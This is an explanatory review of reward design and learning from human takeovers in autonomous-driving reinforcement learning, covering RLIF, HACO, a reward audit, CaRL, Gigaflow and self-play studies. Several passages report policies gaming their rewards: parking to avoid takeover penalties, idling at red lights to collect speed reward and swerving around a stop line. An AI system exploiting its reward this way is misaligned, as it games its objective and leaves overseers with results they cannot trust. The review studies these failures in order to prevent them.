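Late takeovers are also poor training data. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the human takes over just before impact, the robot learns how to avoid a tree but perhaps not how to stay on the path. Delays may also grow as the policy improves, because people trust it more and wait to see whether it will recover. In the paper's trials, supervisors sometimes reacted too late to prevent a crash.

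Zhu and colleagues try to work out which earlier actions deserve the blame. They assume that a person adds up the errors over the last $w$ steps and takes over when the total exceeds some tolerance $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i,a_i) > \alpha$$

Nobody knows the true error cost $c^*$, but the person's takeovers show which stretches of driving were worse. For example, a stretch that triggered a takeover at tolerance 5 had a total cost above 5, so it was worse than a stretch the person let pass at tolerance 3, whose total was at most 3. The method learns a cost for each action from many such pairs, then trains the policy both to copy the human and to avoid high-cost actions. In simulated highway, roundabout and junction driving, this led to fewer crashes than methods that ignore delay. However, the person has to estimate afterwards how late each takeover was.

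The way people rescue cars also explains why HACO's trained car was overcautious. Li and colleagues observe that supervisors typically slow the car down to get it out of danger. The first term favours whatever the human did, which includes far more braking than normal driving does, and no term rewards progress. The trained car drove slowly and often gave way at junctions. Huang and colleagues found the same when they retrained HACO. In one drive they chose as an illustration, the HACO car stopped three times, while the HAIM-DRL car stopped once, to give way at a roundabout.

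### When the takeover is the only reward

RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback), introduced by Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) in *RLIF*, takes its reward entirely from the timing of takeovers. The step before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. The human's driving goes into the training data, but the policy isn't required to copy it. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. It would be better for the policy to learn to avoid that situation than to copy the braking.

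This is very close to the flat cost that left HACO's car parked. RLIF relies on an assumption about when people take over:

$$P(\text{takeover}) = \begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a_h) > Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a_n) + \delta\\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $Q^{\text{ref}}$ is the person's own judgement of how good an action is, and $\beta$ is close to 1, for example 0.95. The person nearly always takes over if their own action seems better than the policy's by more than $\delta$, and rarely otherwise. They would take over from a car that stayed parked on a clear road, because driving on is plainly better. If the assumption holds, the policy has to drive well to avoid takeovers.

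Luo and colleagues tested the method on robots instead of cars. In one simulated walking task, the supervisor's skill was only about 20% of expert level. RLIF reached 103% of expert level when takeovers followed the rule above but only 19% when they came at random, so the useful information came from the timing of the takeovers. The policy also got worse as the supervisor's judgement got worse. With a person supervising a real robot arm, RLIF learned in about 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole every time.

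The assumption often fails on real roads. Drivers react late, and many of their takeovers are about the route, so the penalty would fall on whatever manoeuvre came just before.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, tested a less demanding supervisor, who stopped a simulated lander only when it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid the ground altogether, much as a car can avoid takeovers by staying parked. They prove that avoiding takeovers usually leaves many policies tied for best. Only the ideal policy remains if the supervisor objects to every departure from the ideal action, but if the supervisor objects to one specific mistake, nearly every policy that avoids it ties for best. Among those policies, RLIF favors only the more random ones.

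Their own method, RIFT, breaks the tie by keeping the new policy close to an earlier one, $\pi_0$. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the probability of a takeover, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy departs from the old one, and $\omega$ sets the weight of that departure. With RIFT the lander landed. By the same logic, if $\pi_0$ normally drives on when the road is clear, parking there becomes costly. This remedy needs an earlier policy with some useful skill. HACO started from scratch and had none, but a production car that already drives under supervision does.

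### Later tests of HACO's design

Peng and colleagues dropped the separate takeover cost. Their method, Proxy Value Propagation, sets a target value of +1 for the human's action and −1 for the policy's at every step of a takeover, whereas HACO pushed the two values apart without setting fixed targets. Proxy Value Propagation also draws half of each training batch from takeovers, so these examples still influence training when takeovers become rare. With supervisors using a keyboard, the method reached a test success rate of 0.857 after 40,000 steps.

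In the same comparison, HACO's success rate was only 0.139, despite more training than in the original experiment. Huang and colleagues, whose supervisor used a steering wheel, had matched the original result of 0.83. The difference could be due to the keyboard, the supervisor or chance, but HACO's success rate depends on more than its objective.

To help supervisors react earlier, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, draw the car's predicted path for the next second on the supervisor's screen, so the person can take over before the car reaches the danger. The method treats the human's correction as better than the policy's action at each of the next four predicted steps as well. Applying the correction to many more steps made the results worse, because a correction that suits the present moment may be wrong half a second later. With real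 supervisors, the method reached a success rate of 0.76 after 10,000 steps, against 0.11 for HACO. The human drove for 2,900 of those steps, less than half as many as with HACO.

All these driving results come from simulators, where a late takeover harms nobody. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) have since used a version of Proxy Value Propagation to train a policy on a real vehicle. This version also assigns higher values to the human's driving and penalizes actions that lead to takeovers. The researchers report that the policy learned to drive within a practical training time.

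## An audit of reward functions in nineteen driving papers

HACO's parked car was discovered only when the trained policy failed its tests, although a short calculation would have predicted it. In 2021 Knox and colleagues did similar calculations for other researchers' published reward functions. They gathered 19 papers on RL for driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and developed eight checks for faults in a reward. They reconstructed the full reward for ten of the papers, usually by writing to the researchers. This was necessary because only one of the ten papers had included the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a drive.

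| Check | The fault | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reward shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of a result | 13 of 19 papers clearly, 2 more arguably |
| 2. Preference order | The reward ranks two drives the opposite way from people | 7 of 9 testable rewards |
| 3. Indifference point | The reward accepts more risk than people would | All 9 |
| 4. Loopholes | A policy can earn reward through behaviour nobody wanted | One mild case |
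| 5. Missing attributes | The reward ignores a result that matters, such as comfort | No count |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same result, such as collisions and repair costs | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until the policy drove well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem it set | 9 of 10 papers |

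A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault. The last four are warnings.

### Rewards for a way of driving

A reward can measure results, such as reaching the destination or hitting something. To speed up learning, designers can also reward behaviour that usually leads to good results, which RL researchers call reward shaping. The shaped rewards in the audit favoured overtaking, steering straight ahead, staying in one lane, keeping to the lane's centre and leaving the turn signal off. Wayve's 2018 reward for distance travelled was one of only four without shaping.

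Each of these habits can be wrong in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. Jaritz and colleagues noticed a milder case when they trained a policy to race in a video game. Their car did not take the best line, partly because the reward kept it in the centre of the track.

Knox and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Careful drivers tend to stay near the centre of the lane, so centring is a fair sign of careful driving. But a policy trained hard on centring may stay there when it ought to swerve, and centring is then a poor sign of careful driving. A trade-off between two results that people want for themselves is different. Penalising fuel use discourages hard acceleration, which a car occasionally needs to escape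 a collision, but if the designer has weighted both correctly, the penalty for the collision far outweighs the penalty for the fuel. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a theoretical paper on stand-in rewards, concludes that they must meet demanding standards before they are safe to optimise.

Some kinds of shaping are safe in the sense that they leave the best policy unchanged. The best known gives every state a potential $\Phi$, for example a higher one nearer the destination, and adds to each step's reward

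$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With $\gamma = 1$, these additions sum to the potential at the end of the drive minus the potential at the start. A car gains no extra reward by driving in a circle, and if every drive ends at potential zero, all drives from the same start receive the same total extra reward. The additions can therefore guide learning without changing which drive is best. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping, but none separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed a guarantee that it leaves the best drive unchanged.

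### Crashing halfway or staying parked

People find it easier to say which of two drives is better than to score a single drive. The second check therefore relies on comparisons, and a drive that nearly everyone prefers to another should have the higher return. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten reward functions (in the tenth, a collision seems to have been impossible), and seven of the nine gave the drive that ended in a crash the higher return.

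A reward that Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka published in 2019 for a simulated roundabout shows how this happens. Ten times a second, the car receives up to 5 points for its speed and loses 0.1 for the time spent. A collision costs 10 points, about as much as the car earns in a fifth of a second. On a 125-metre route at the best-paid speed, the returns are:

- 1,225 for completing the route
- 601.5 for crashing halfway
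- −50 for staying parked until the 50-second time limit

The trained car still has a reason to avoid crashing. Completing the route earns twice as much as crashing halfway, because a collision ends the drive and the car earns nothing for the rest of the route. The fault matters when the car must choose between taking a risk and waiting. Suppose an obstacle blocks the road and will not move. The car loses one point for each second it waits, so with more than about ten seconds left before the time limit, driving into the obstacle gives the higher return.

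The calculations involve some guesswork. Knox and colleagues assumed a one-kilometre route where a paper gave no length, and left out discounting, which they regard as part of the learning method rather than the task. One of the seven rewards was for the racing game, where road safety is a poor standard. But most of the gaps are so wide that different assumptions would not reverse them.

### The indifference point

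The two remaining rewards ranked the parked car above the crash, which still leaves open how many crashes they would accept in exchange for successful trips. Suppose a policy completes a fraction $p$ of its drives and crashes halfway through the rest. The reward is indifferent between this policy and staying parked when both have the same expected return:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

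At that value of $p$, the policy completes $p/(1-p)$ trips for every crash, and the crashed trip adds another half. For trips of length $L$, the distance per crash is therefore

$$D = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right)L$$

Take a simple reward of +1 per kilometre, with a penalty $c$ for a crash, and a trip of 10 km. A successful trip returns 10, a crash halfway returns $5-c$ and a parked car returns 0. Setting $10p + (1-p)(5-c) = 0$ gives $p/(1-p) = (c-5)/10$, and so

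$$D = \left(\frac{c-5}{10} + \frac{1}{2}\right)\times 10 = c$$

A car that earns 1 point per kilometre and loses $c$ points per crash scores the same as a parked car if it crashes once every $c$ kilometres, whatever the trip length. With a penalty of 100, a car that crashes every 101 km scores better than one that stays parked. If $c$ is below 5, even a car certain to crash halfway through its trip scores better than a parked one.

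LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds, had the strictest reward in the audit. It subtracts one point per second, a little for each change of speed, and $1000(v^2+0.5)$ for a collision at $v$ metres per second. At the system's average speed of 1.35 m/s, a crash halfway along a 40-metre route scores about −2,342, while a successful drive scores about −31 and staying parked about −120. The audit's appendix gives −515.71 for the crash, which omits the speed term, but its final answer includes it. The indifference point, where driving and staying parked score the same, is a success probability of $p = 0.96$, or one crash every 1.02 km. The other reward that passed the second check, for crossing junctions with a blocked view, has an indifference point of one crash every 110 metres.

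Knox and colleagues based their human standard on crashes reported to US police in 2014 and 2015. They estimated that the crash rate acceptable under LeTS-Drive's reward is 2,000 times that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, which implies that the drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per crash. They assumed that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37, so a sober driver of the same age would drive about 75,000 km per crash, and drivers in their fifties go further still. The comparison is rough because police never hear of many minor bumps that a simulator would count, but that can't account for a gap this large. Under the simple reward above, matching the sober teenager would require a crash penalty of 75,000, equal to the reward for 7,500 completed trips.

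### The same sum for takeovers

The arithmetic is the same if the penalty falls on takeovers instead of crashes. With +1 per kilometre and a penalty of $k$ per takeover, driving with one takeover every $k$ kilometres earns a net reward of zero, the same as parking.

To compare $k$ with human crash rates, a designer also has to know how many takeovers prevent a crash. If one in a hundred does, a car at the indifference point would crash every $100k$ kilometres without its supervisor, and a penalty of 750 corresponds to the sober teenager's 75,000 km. If better navigation then eliminates half of all takeovers, all of them harmless, one in fifty of the remaining takeovers prevents a crash. At the same penalty of 750, a car at the indifference point would now crash every 37,500 km without its supervisor, so the penalty has to double to maintain the same standard. A fixed takeover penalty therefore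 sets a weaker crash standard as developers remove harmless takeovers, which are often the easiest to remove.

### Would a strict penalty stop the car from moving?

One objection is that a beginner can't learn under a penalty of 75,000. If the car crashes once per kilometre, it loses an average of 74,999 points per kilometre. Staying parked scores better, so the car learns to do that and gets no more practice. On this view, the car needs a smaller crash penalty to learn at all.

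Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen and suggest either starting from a policy that already drives fairly well or treating leniency as temporary shaping. With shaping, the designer sets the true penalty at the level people want but starts training with a much smaller one and raises it as the car improves. For example, a penalty of 0.5 still makes driving worthwhile when the car crashes every kilometre, and the penalty can rise to 50 once the car drives 100 km between crashes. Training ends at the full penalty, so the final objective is the intended one. The researchers add that a lenient penalty would have to rise anyway, since one that discourages crashes early in training has little effect once the policy rarely crashes.

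They did not test this schedule. Near its end, crashes are still rare and the penalty is huge, a combination that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed makes estimates of the return very noisy. The case for a lenient final penalty is also weaker for a car that can already drive, and good starting policies are now common. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys many methods that begin with one.

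### Loopholes, and how designers fix them

A loophole is a way to collect reward without doing what the designer wanted. The textbook example is an agent that moves in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. DeepMind (2020) calls this specification gaming and attributes it to the task description, since the learning algorithm worked correctly. To test for a loophole, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a drive with some odd behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and comparing the two returns. If the original drive has the higher return, the reward function encourages the behaviour.

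The audit found no dramatic loopholes in the driving papers, but *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) later reported one. They retrained Roach, a widely used RL driver for the CARLA simulator, whose reward includes points for matching a target speed. At a red light the target is zero, so a stationary car earns all of those points with no risk of a collision. CARLA's lights stay red for long periods and green only briefly, and some policies learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. Most stopped doing this with more training, but even a fully trained car slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light and sped up again once past it.

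Dramatic loopholes may be rare in published reward functions because designers remove them first. All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their reward had used trial and error: they wrote down a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched it drive and changed the weights or terms until they liked the result. This method exposes obvious failures, such as a car that drives in circles, but it fits the reward to one algorithm, one set of roads and one length of training. The final run is often longer than the trial runs, so the reward may have effects that nobody saw during tuning. Comparisons between algorithms also become unfair, because the reward favors the one used during tuning. Knox and colleagues see no harm in tuning a separate shaping reward this way, or in correcting the true reward when a drive reveals something about what people want.

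Booth, Knox and colleagues, several of them the same researchers, returned to the practice in 2023 in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They describe it as tempting because the true measure of success may be a single point at the end of the task, so experts search by hand for a denser reward that speeds up learning. The two dangers in the paper's subtitle are overfitting and invalid task specifications.

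The audit had little immediate effect on how researchers designed reward functions. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the driving papers they reviewed still added up separate terms, often without weights, and that nine ignored comfort. They also criticised the eight checks, arguing that nobody can search by hand for every loophole in a task as complex as driving. That criticism is fair for the fourth check, but the second and third need only a few lines of arithmetic.

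### CaRL: one reward for covering the route

Jaeger and colleagues cite the audit and replace the usual sum with a single source of reward, progress along the route. At each step the car receives

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{t,i} - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route covered in that step, so a whole drive can earn at most 100 points. Each $p_{t,i}$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the reward while the car breaks a minor rule. Speeding, for instance, reduces the factor steadily to zero at 8 km/h over the limit, and driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane sets it to zero at once. The drive ends after a serious failure, such as a collision, leaving the road, running a red light or standing still for more than 90 seconds. $T$ is an extra penalty of 1 point for collisions and running red lights, and 0 otherwise.

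CaRL's simple reward gives the policy fewer hints than Roach's, and it did worse with smaller batches. With 256 examples per update, policies trained with Roach's reward had a CARLA driving score of 34, and those trained with CaRL's had 21. (The score is the percentage of the route covered, reduced for each infraction.) With batches of 1,024, the score fell to 2 with Roach's reward and rose to 38 with CaRL's. On many routes, the policy trained with Roach's reward had settled into standing still, which kept its position and heading perfect. Larger batches allow developers to train on many simulators at once, so the CaRL team could go from 10 million steps of experience to 300 million.

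| Driver | Method | CARLA driving score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 |
| CaRL | RL | 64 |
| PlanT | Imitation | 62 |
| Roach | RL | 22 |
| Think2Drive | RL | 7 |

PDM-Lite has an unusual advantage because it receives the type of each dangerous scenario in advance. On nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic, CaRL scored 91.3 out of 100 when other vehicles repeated their recorded motion and 90.6 when they reacted to it. These scores were higher than those of earlier learned planners but lower than the best rule-based planner's 92.8 and 92.1. In all these tests CaRL received the exact positions of other road users from the simulator, and it has not driven a real car.

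CaRL's reward handles the loopholes in the audit well. A car can't earn reward twice for the same stretch of route, and waiting at a green light earns nothing. The paper also states its reward, discount factor and stopping conditions in full, which satisfies the eighth check. CaRL removes most of the shaping, including every target speed computed by a rule-based planner. It still includes one factor that falls from 1 at the lane's centre to 0 at the lane marking, because without it the car ignored lanes.

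Jaeger and colleagues' reward function fails the second check, because a crash halfway along the route returns $50 - 1 = 49$ points and a parked car gets 0. On a one-kilometre route, the crash penalty equals the reward for ten metres, so a crash any time after the first ten metres scores higher than staying parked. They chose a small penalty deliberately, so that a car early in training would not lose points for setting off. This is the leniency warned about in the audit, and the penalty does not increase later.

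Suppose the car has covered half its route and reaches a junction where turning carries a probability $q$ of crashing. If it gives up, it ends with 50 points. If it turns, its expected score is $100(1-q) + 49q$, which is higher than 50 unless $q$ exceeds 98%. Training discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, which at the car's average speed lowers the threshold to roughly 80%. The objective still favours waiting if a short wait would make the turn safe, but it almost never favours giving up, which is what a driverless car should do when it can't proceed safely.

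The team had to change the reward for nuPlan because the policy drove aggressively. Clips last 15 seconds, and a car that finished its route early had no more reward to lose. The team added a bonus for every moment without a serious failure, worth 60 of the 100 points. With this bonus, a parked car gets 60 points and a car that crashes halfway through the clip gets about 50, so the nuPlan version passes the second check. Its indifference point is still about one crash per three-quarters of a clip. The best nuPlan scores, 93.9 and 93.1, came from another version that copied the benchmark's weighted sum and trained for twice as long. Jaeger and colleagues advise against using that version in general, because in CARLA it again produced a car that did not drive. It works in nuPlan partly because each clip starts with the car already moving.

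### Learning the reward from people

CaRL's designers still chose every penalty by hand. Gigaflow, also from 2025, randomises the reward weights during training so that its users can choose them afterwards. Knox and colleagues had suggested expressing every part of the reward in money, using figures such as the $11.6 million that the US Department of Transportation assigned in 2020 to preventing one statistical death. If each kilometre were worth a dollar and deaths were the only cost, the net reward would be zero at one death per 11.6 million km.

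Much of the recent work learns the reward, or parts of it, from human comparisons. People watch two drives and say which is better. A common model assumes that the probability of choosing drive 1 depends on the two returns:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{G(\tau_1)}}{e^{G(\tau_1)} + e^{G(\tau_2)}}$$

Training adjusts the reward function until it predicts the choices well. Some methods skip the reward and train the policy directly on the comparisons. One of these, TakeAD, by Yang and colleagues, builds its pairs from expert takeovers. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that training on preferences alone tends to be unstable, and combines preferences with reward scores for every candidate path.

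Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) turn the second check into a tool in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They count the pairs of drives that a reward ranks as a person does, $P$, and the pairs it ranks the other way, $Q$. Without ties, the coefficient is $(P-Q)/(P+Q)$, which runs from −1 to 1. They asked 11 RL practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Six of them saw the coefficient, and policies trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the other five. The groups were small and the results varied widely. The practitioners who saw the coefficient still changed their weights 44 times on average.

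Muslimani and colleagues also trained rewards to maximize a smooth version of the coefficient, and tested them in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. When the preference pairs favoured aggressive driving, the method learned a collision penalty close to zero, and the resulting cars collided more often than cars trained on the game's default reward. When the pairs favoured timid driving, it learned a penalty nearly five times the default. The method worked as intended in both cases, so how cautious a learned reward is depends on the preferences used to train it.

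A reward function can also have a perfect coefficient and a very lax indifference point. In the simple reward of +1 per kilometre, any crash penalty above 5 ranks the parked car above the crash halfway, so penalties of 6 and 75,000 agree with people equally well on the three drives in the audit. Yet the indifference point is a crash every 6 km with the first penalty and every 75,000 km with the second. To tell them apart, a designer would have to ask people about risks, such as whether a 10 km trip is worth a 1 in 7,500 chance of a crash, and few people have reliable intuitions about such odds.

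Other researchers automate the trial and error. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model writes candidate rewards, and the software keeps those that agree best with earlier preferences. It then trains a driver on each, and a second model that can interpret video compares the results. This saves a lot of labour, but the reward can still overfit to the conditions of the search. Yang and colleagues find that designers of post-training methods still usually set the weights between reward terms by hand, and that a policy can raise its combined score by exploiting an easy term without driving any better. They recommend examining each term's score separately.

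## Gigaflow, 2025: learning to drive by self-play

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained in Gigaflow, a simulator from Apple. The policy learned by self-play, meaning that copies of it also controlled the other road users during training. Each driver got a different, randomly drawn set of reward weights, whereas most designers of driving rewards look for one good set. The training used no human driving data or stored scenarios.

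Self-play had already produced programs that beat the best humans at chess and Go. It is appealing because the opponents improve along with the learner, so practice stays difficult without anyone designing harder exercises.

### A world of copies

Gigaflow represents traffic as moving boxes on a map and renders no camera images, which makes it very fast. It uses eight road maps from the CARLA simulator, with 136 km of lanes in total, and stretches, skews or mirrors them into 128 variants. Each simulated world has 1 to 150 road users. They start at random places and head for random destinations, some via up to three waypoints.

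Every 0.3 seconds, each road user receives the shape of the nearby road, the state of the traffic lights, and the position, size and speed of up to 20 neighbours, but not where they are going. It then chooses one of 12 changes to its acceleration and steering. A single network of three million parameters makes these choices for all road users, from a box the size of a pedestrian to one seven metres long.

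### The reward and its random weights

The reward adds up separate terms, as most rewards in the 2021 audit did. The main ones are:

| Term | Reward or penalty | Range of the random weight |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | +1 for reaching a waypoint or the destination | none |
| Collision | $-(\alpha + 0.1v)$ at $v$ metres per second | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | $-\alpha$ | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing the line at a red light | $-\alpha$ | 0 to 1 |
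| Harsh acceleration or jerk | $-\alpha$ for each limit exceeded | 0 to 0.1 |
| Driving against the lane's direction | a penalty that grows with the angle and the speed | 0.00025 to 0.025 |

Smaller terms concern reversing, keeping to a preferred position in the lane, moving forward and taking time.

At the start of each episode, the simulator draws new weights for every driver. A driver with a collision weight near 3 avoids risks that a driver with a weight near 0 will take, and a driver with a low red-light weight may run the light to arrive sooner. A few drivers are willing to go against traffic. The policy receives the weights of the car it controls as an input, so a single network learns all these styles, and a user can choose one later by setting the weights. The policy never receives the other cars' weights, so it has to drive in a way that works around both careful and reckless drivers.

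The simulator also impairs some drivers. Up to 5% occasionally fail to detect other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. The training data leaves out these drivers' own experience, so the policy does not learn to drive like them, but it must still avoid hitting them.

Even the strictest collision weight is lenient by the audit's standards, since the penalty for a crash at 10 metres per second only equals the reward for four waypoints. The discount factor, however, gives unusually high weight to later events. At 0.999 per step, a collision a minute ahead keeps 82% of its full weight, far more than under Wayve's 2018 setting. Discounting still reduces the value of rewards delayed by waiting, and long red lights could teach drivers to run them, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights to ten seconds in training. The trained policy still waited at much longer red lights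 in later tests.

### Situations nobody wrote

Difficult situations arise because many drivers with different destinations share the same roads. For example, two cars may reach a junction where the lights are off, or a queue may form behind a crash and someone has to turn round. As training went on, the researchers saw cars take turns at merges, get through crowded roundabouts and clear gridlock.

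One diagnostic test closed all but one lane of a motorway. After $10^8$ steps of experience (one step is one decision by one driver), the cars left their lanes and crashed. After $10^9$ steps, they avoided each other but could not merge across several lanes. After $10^{11}$ steps, or about 90 million km, every car got through reliably.

The full run lasted $10^{12}$ steps, which is 1.6 billion km or 9,500 years of driving. It took just under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. At the paper's estimate of less than $5 per million km, the whole run cost less than $8,000.

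Most of that driving is uneventful and provides little training signal, a problem Wayve also had as its car improved. Gigaflow therefore discards the steps that went about as well as the critic had predicted, which removes roughly 80% of the data and more than doubles the speed of training. Discarding this much is practical because simulated driving takes little compute to generate.

### Scores in other people's simulators

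Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three outside benchmarks without further training. In two of them, the other cars are controlled by variants of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead.

| Benchmark | Other vehicles | Gigaflow | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three route sets | Scripted, with staged hazards | 94.7 | 88.3 |
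| nuPlan | IDM along lane centres | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | IDM along recorded human paths | 99.2 | 94.3 |

The researchers devised the Waymax score themselves, but Gigaflow also did better on the underlying counts. It collided in 0.43% of scenes, compared with 4.59% for the best imitation policy. The researchers reviewed all 187 of its Waymax collisions and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. They were assessing their own system, though many cases were clear-cut, such as scenes that began with two road users already overlapping.

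These are strong results for a policy trained without IDM traffic. But the nuPlan and Waymax scenes last only 8 to 14 seconds, and in all three benchmarks the simulator gave the policy the positions of other road users, so it didn't have to work them out from sensor data.

### Three million kilometres

To measure reliability over long distances, the researchers returned to Gigaflow, where the policy drove more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years, between incidents. They counted any collision or departure from the road as an incident. For comparison, they cite about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers, and as little as 24,800 km per crash for ride-hail drivers in San Francisco.

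The conditions of this test were much easier than those of training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues:

- gave every driver the same cautious weights, including the maximum collision weight of 3
- limited each world to 50 drivers, with clear space around each at the start
- removed the random noise from the cars' motion and restored CARLA's ordinary traffic lights
- let the policy decide 15 times a second instead of about three
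- made every car appear 10 cm larger to the policy than it was

The paper presents the result as a demonstration of robust traffic simulation, and the settings are reasonable for that purpose. The result is a weak comparison with human drivers, because the simulated driver shared the road only with cautious copies of itself, at an average speed of about 20 km/h. The paper does define incidents more strictly than the police do, which strengthens Gigaflow's side of the comparison.

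### The same policy in different traffic

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) measured how much the other drivers matter. Its benchmark, BehaviorBench, starts each scene from a recording of real traffic. The tested policy controls one car and a separate traffic model controls the other vehicles. The scene ends when the tested car reaches its goal, collides or leaves the road. The benchmark has 1,000 deliberately difficult scenes, with crossing paths, dense traffic and turns across oncoming cars, and another 1,000 sampled at random.

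They trained policies by self-play for $10^{11}$ steps with two fixed-weight rewards. The simple reward covers only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road. The complex reward adds comfort, lane keeping, forward progress and a penalty for reversing. Its weights for driving style match those of Gigaflow's cautious drivers in the 3-million-km test.

With the simple reward, the share of scenes in which the tested car caused a collision was:

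| Who drove the other cars | Difficult scenes | Random scenes |
|---|---|---|
| The same policy | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| A policy with random weights, set to aggressive | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| The same random-weight policy, set to normal | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| IDM | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| SMART, a model that imitates human drivers | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| The random-weight policy, set to cautious | 5.9% | 2.1% |
| Log replay | 21.2% | 9.5% |

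Replacing the copies with IDM cars multiplied the collision rate by eight in the difficult scenes. Throughout training, the rate among copies stayed close to zero, while the rate among IDM cars stayed about ten times higher and did not steadily improve. The gap was even wider with the complex reward.

Cautious traffic was more dangerous for this policy than aggressive traffic, probably because the policy drives assertively and was trained among copies of itself. Aggressive cars behave much like those copies, while a hesitant car stops where a copy of the policy would have gone. The log-replay figure is harder to interpret because recorded cars can't react. Two rule-based planners still caused collisions in under 4% of the same replayed scenes, though partly because they drove so timidly that they reached the goal in at most about a fifth of them.

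The self-play policy reached its goal in 80% of the difficult scenes with IDM traffic, against 25% for the better rule-based planner, and had the higher overall score. But its low collision rate depended on the kind of traffic it drove in.

### What a distance between incidents measures

The 3 million km is an estimate of how far the policy drives between incidents, on average, when the other road users are cautious copies of itself. Its safety on a public road depends on its incident rate among the people who use that road, which could be much higher.

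Miles per takeover have the opposite weakness: the other road users are real, but the supervisor's action hides the outcome.

The problem is less serious in chess than in driving. Chess is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A perfect strategy for such a game can't do worse against an unusual opponent than against a perfect one. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most successes of self-play come from games of roughly this kind, and that driving probably isn't one. Two drivers who meet at a junction both want to avoid a crash. Either can go first as long as they agree on who does, and copies of one policy can learn to coordinate by a rule that no human follows.

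### Tartu: who gives way?

A group at the University of Tartu in Estonia found such a rule. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed Gigaflow's training method, including its random weights, and aimed to eventually put the policy in a real car in the city. They trained two networks, one of them a transformer, on a detailed map with 436 km of Tartu's lanes. The networks had about 600,000 parameters each and trained for 8 to 10 days on one GPU.

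The transformer learned several skills that its reward did not specify. In 127 of 128 tests in which the car started in the wrong lane for a turn, it moved to the correct lane before turning, although for left turns it changed lanes only one to three seconds beforehand. There were no collisions in 63 tests in which two cars approached a junction or roundabout on course to collide, one on the main road and the other on a side road with a give-way line.

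But in 59% of those encounters, the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road. When the researchers hid the line from the policy, the order changed in only one of the 63. The cars had learned to negotiate but not who has priority, and nothing in the reward favoured the legal order. All 63 encounters would count as successes if we counted only incidents. But a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait, so avoiding a collision would depend on one of them braking in time.

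The car stopped for a pedestrian waiting at a crossing in 39% of tests. When the pedestrian was already walking across, the car drove behind them in 71% of tests, stopped before the crossing in 14% and cut in front of them in 15%.

The policy also learned to avoid the red-light penalty by driving around the stop line. The penalty applied when a car crossed the line, which covered only the lanes entering the junction, so some cars swerved into the oncoming lane to get past it. This maneuver accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers reviewed in CARLA. Most of the others occurred because CARLA also penalizes a car that has passed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

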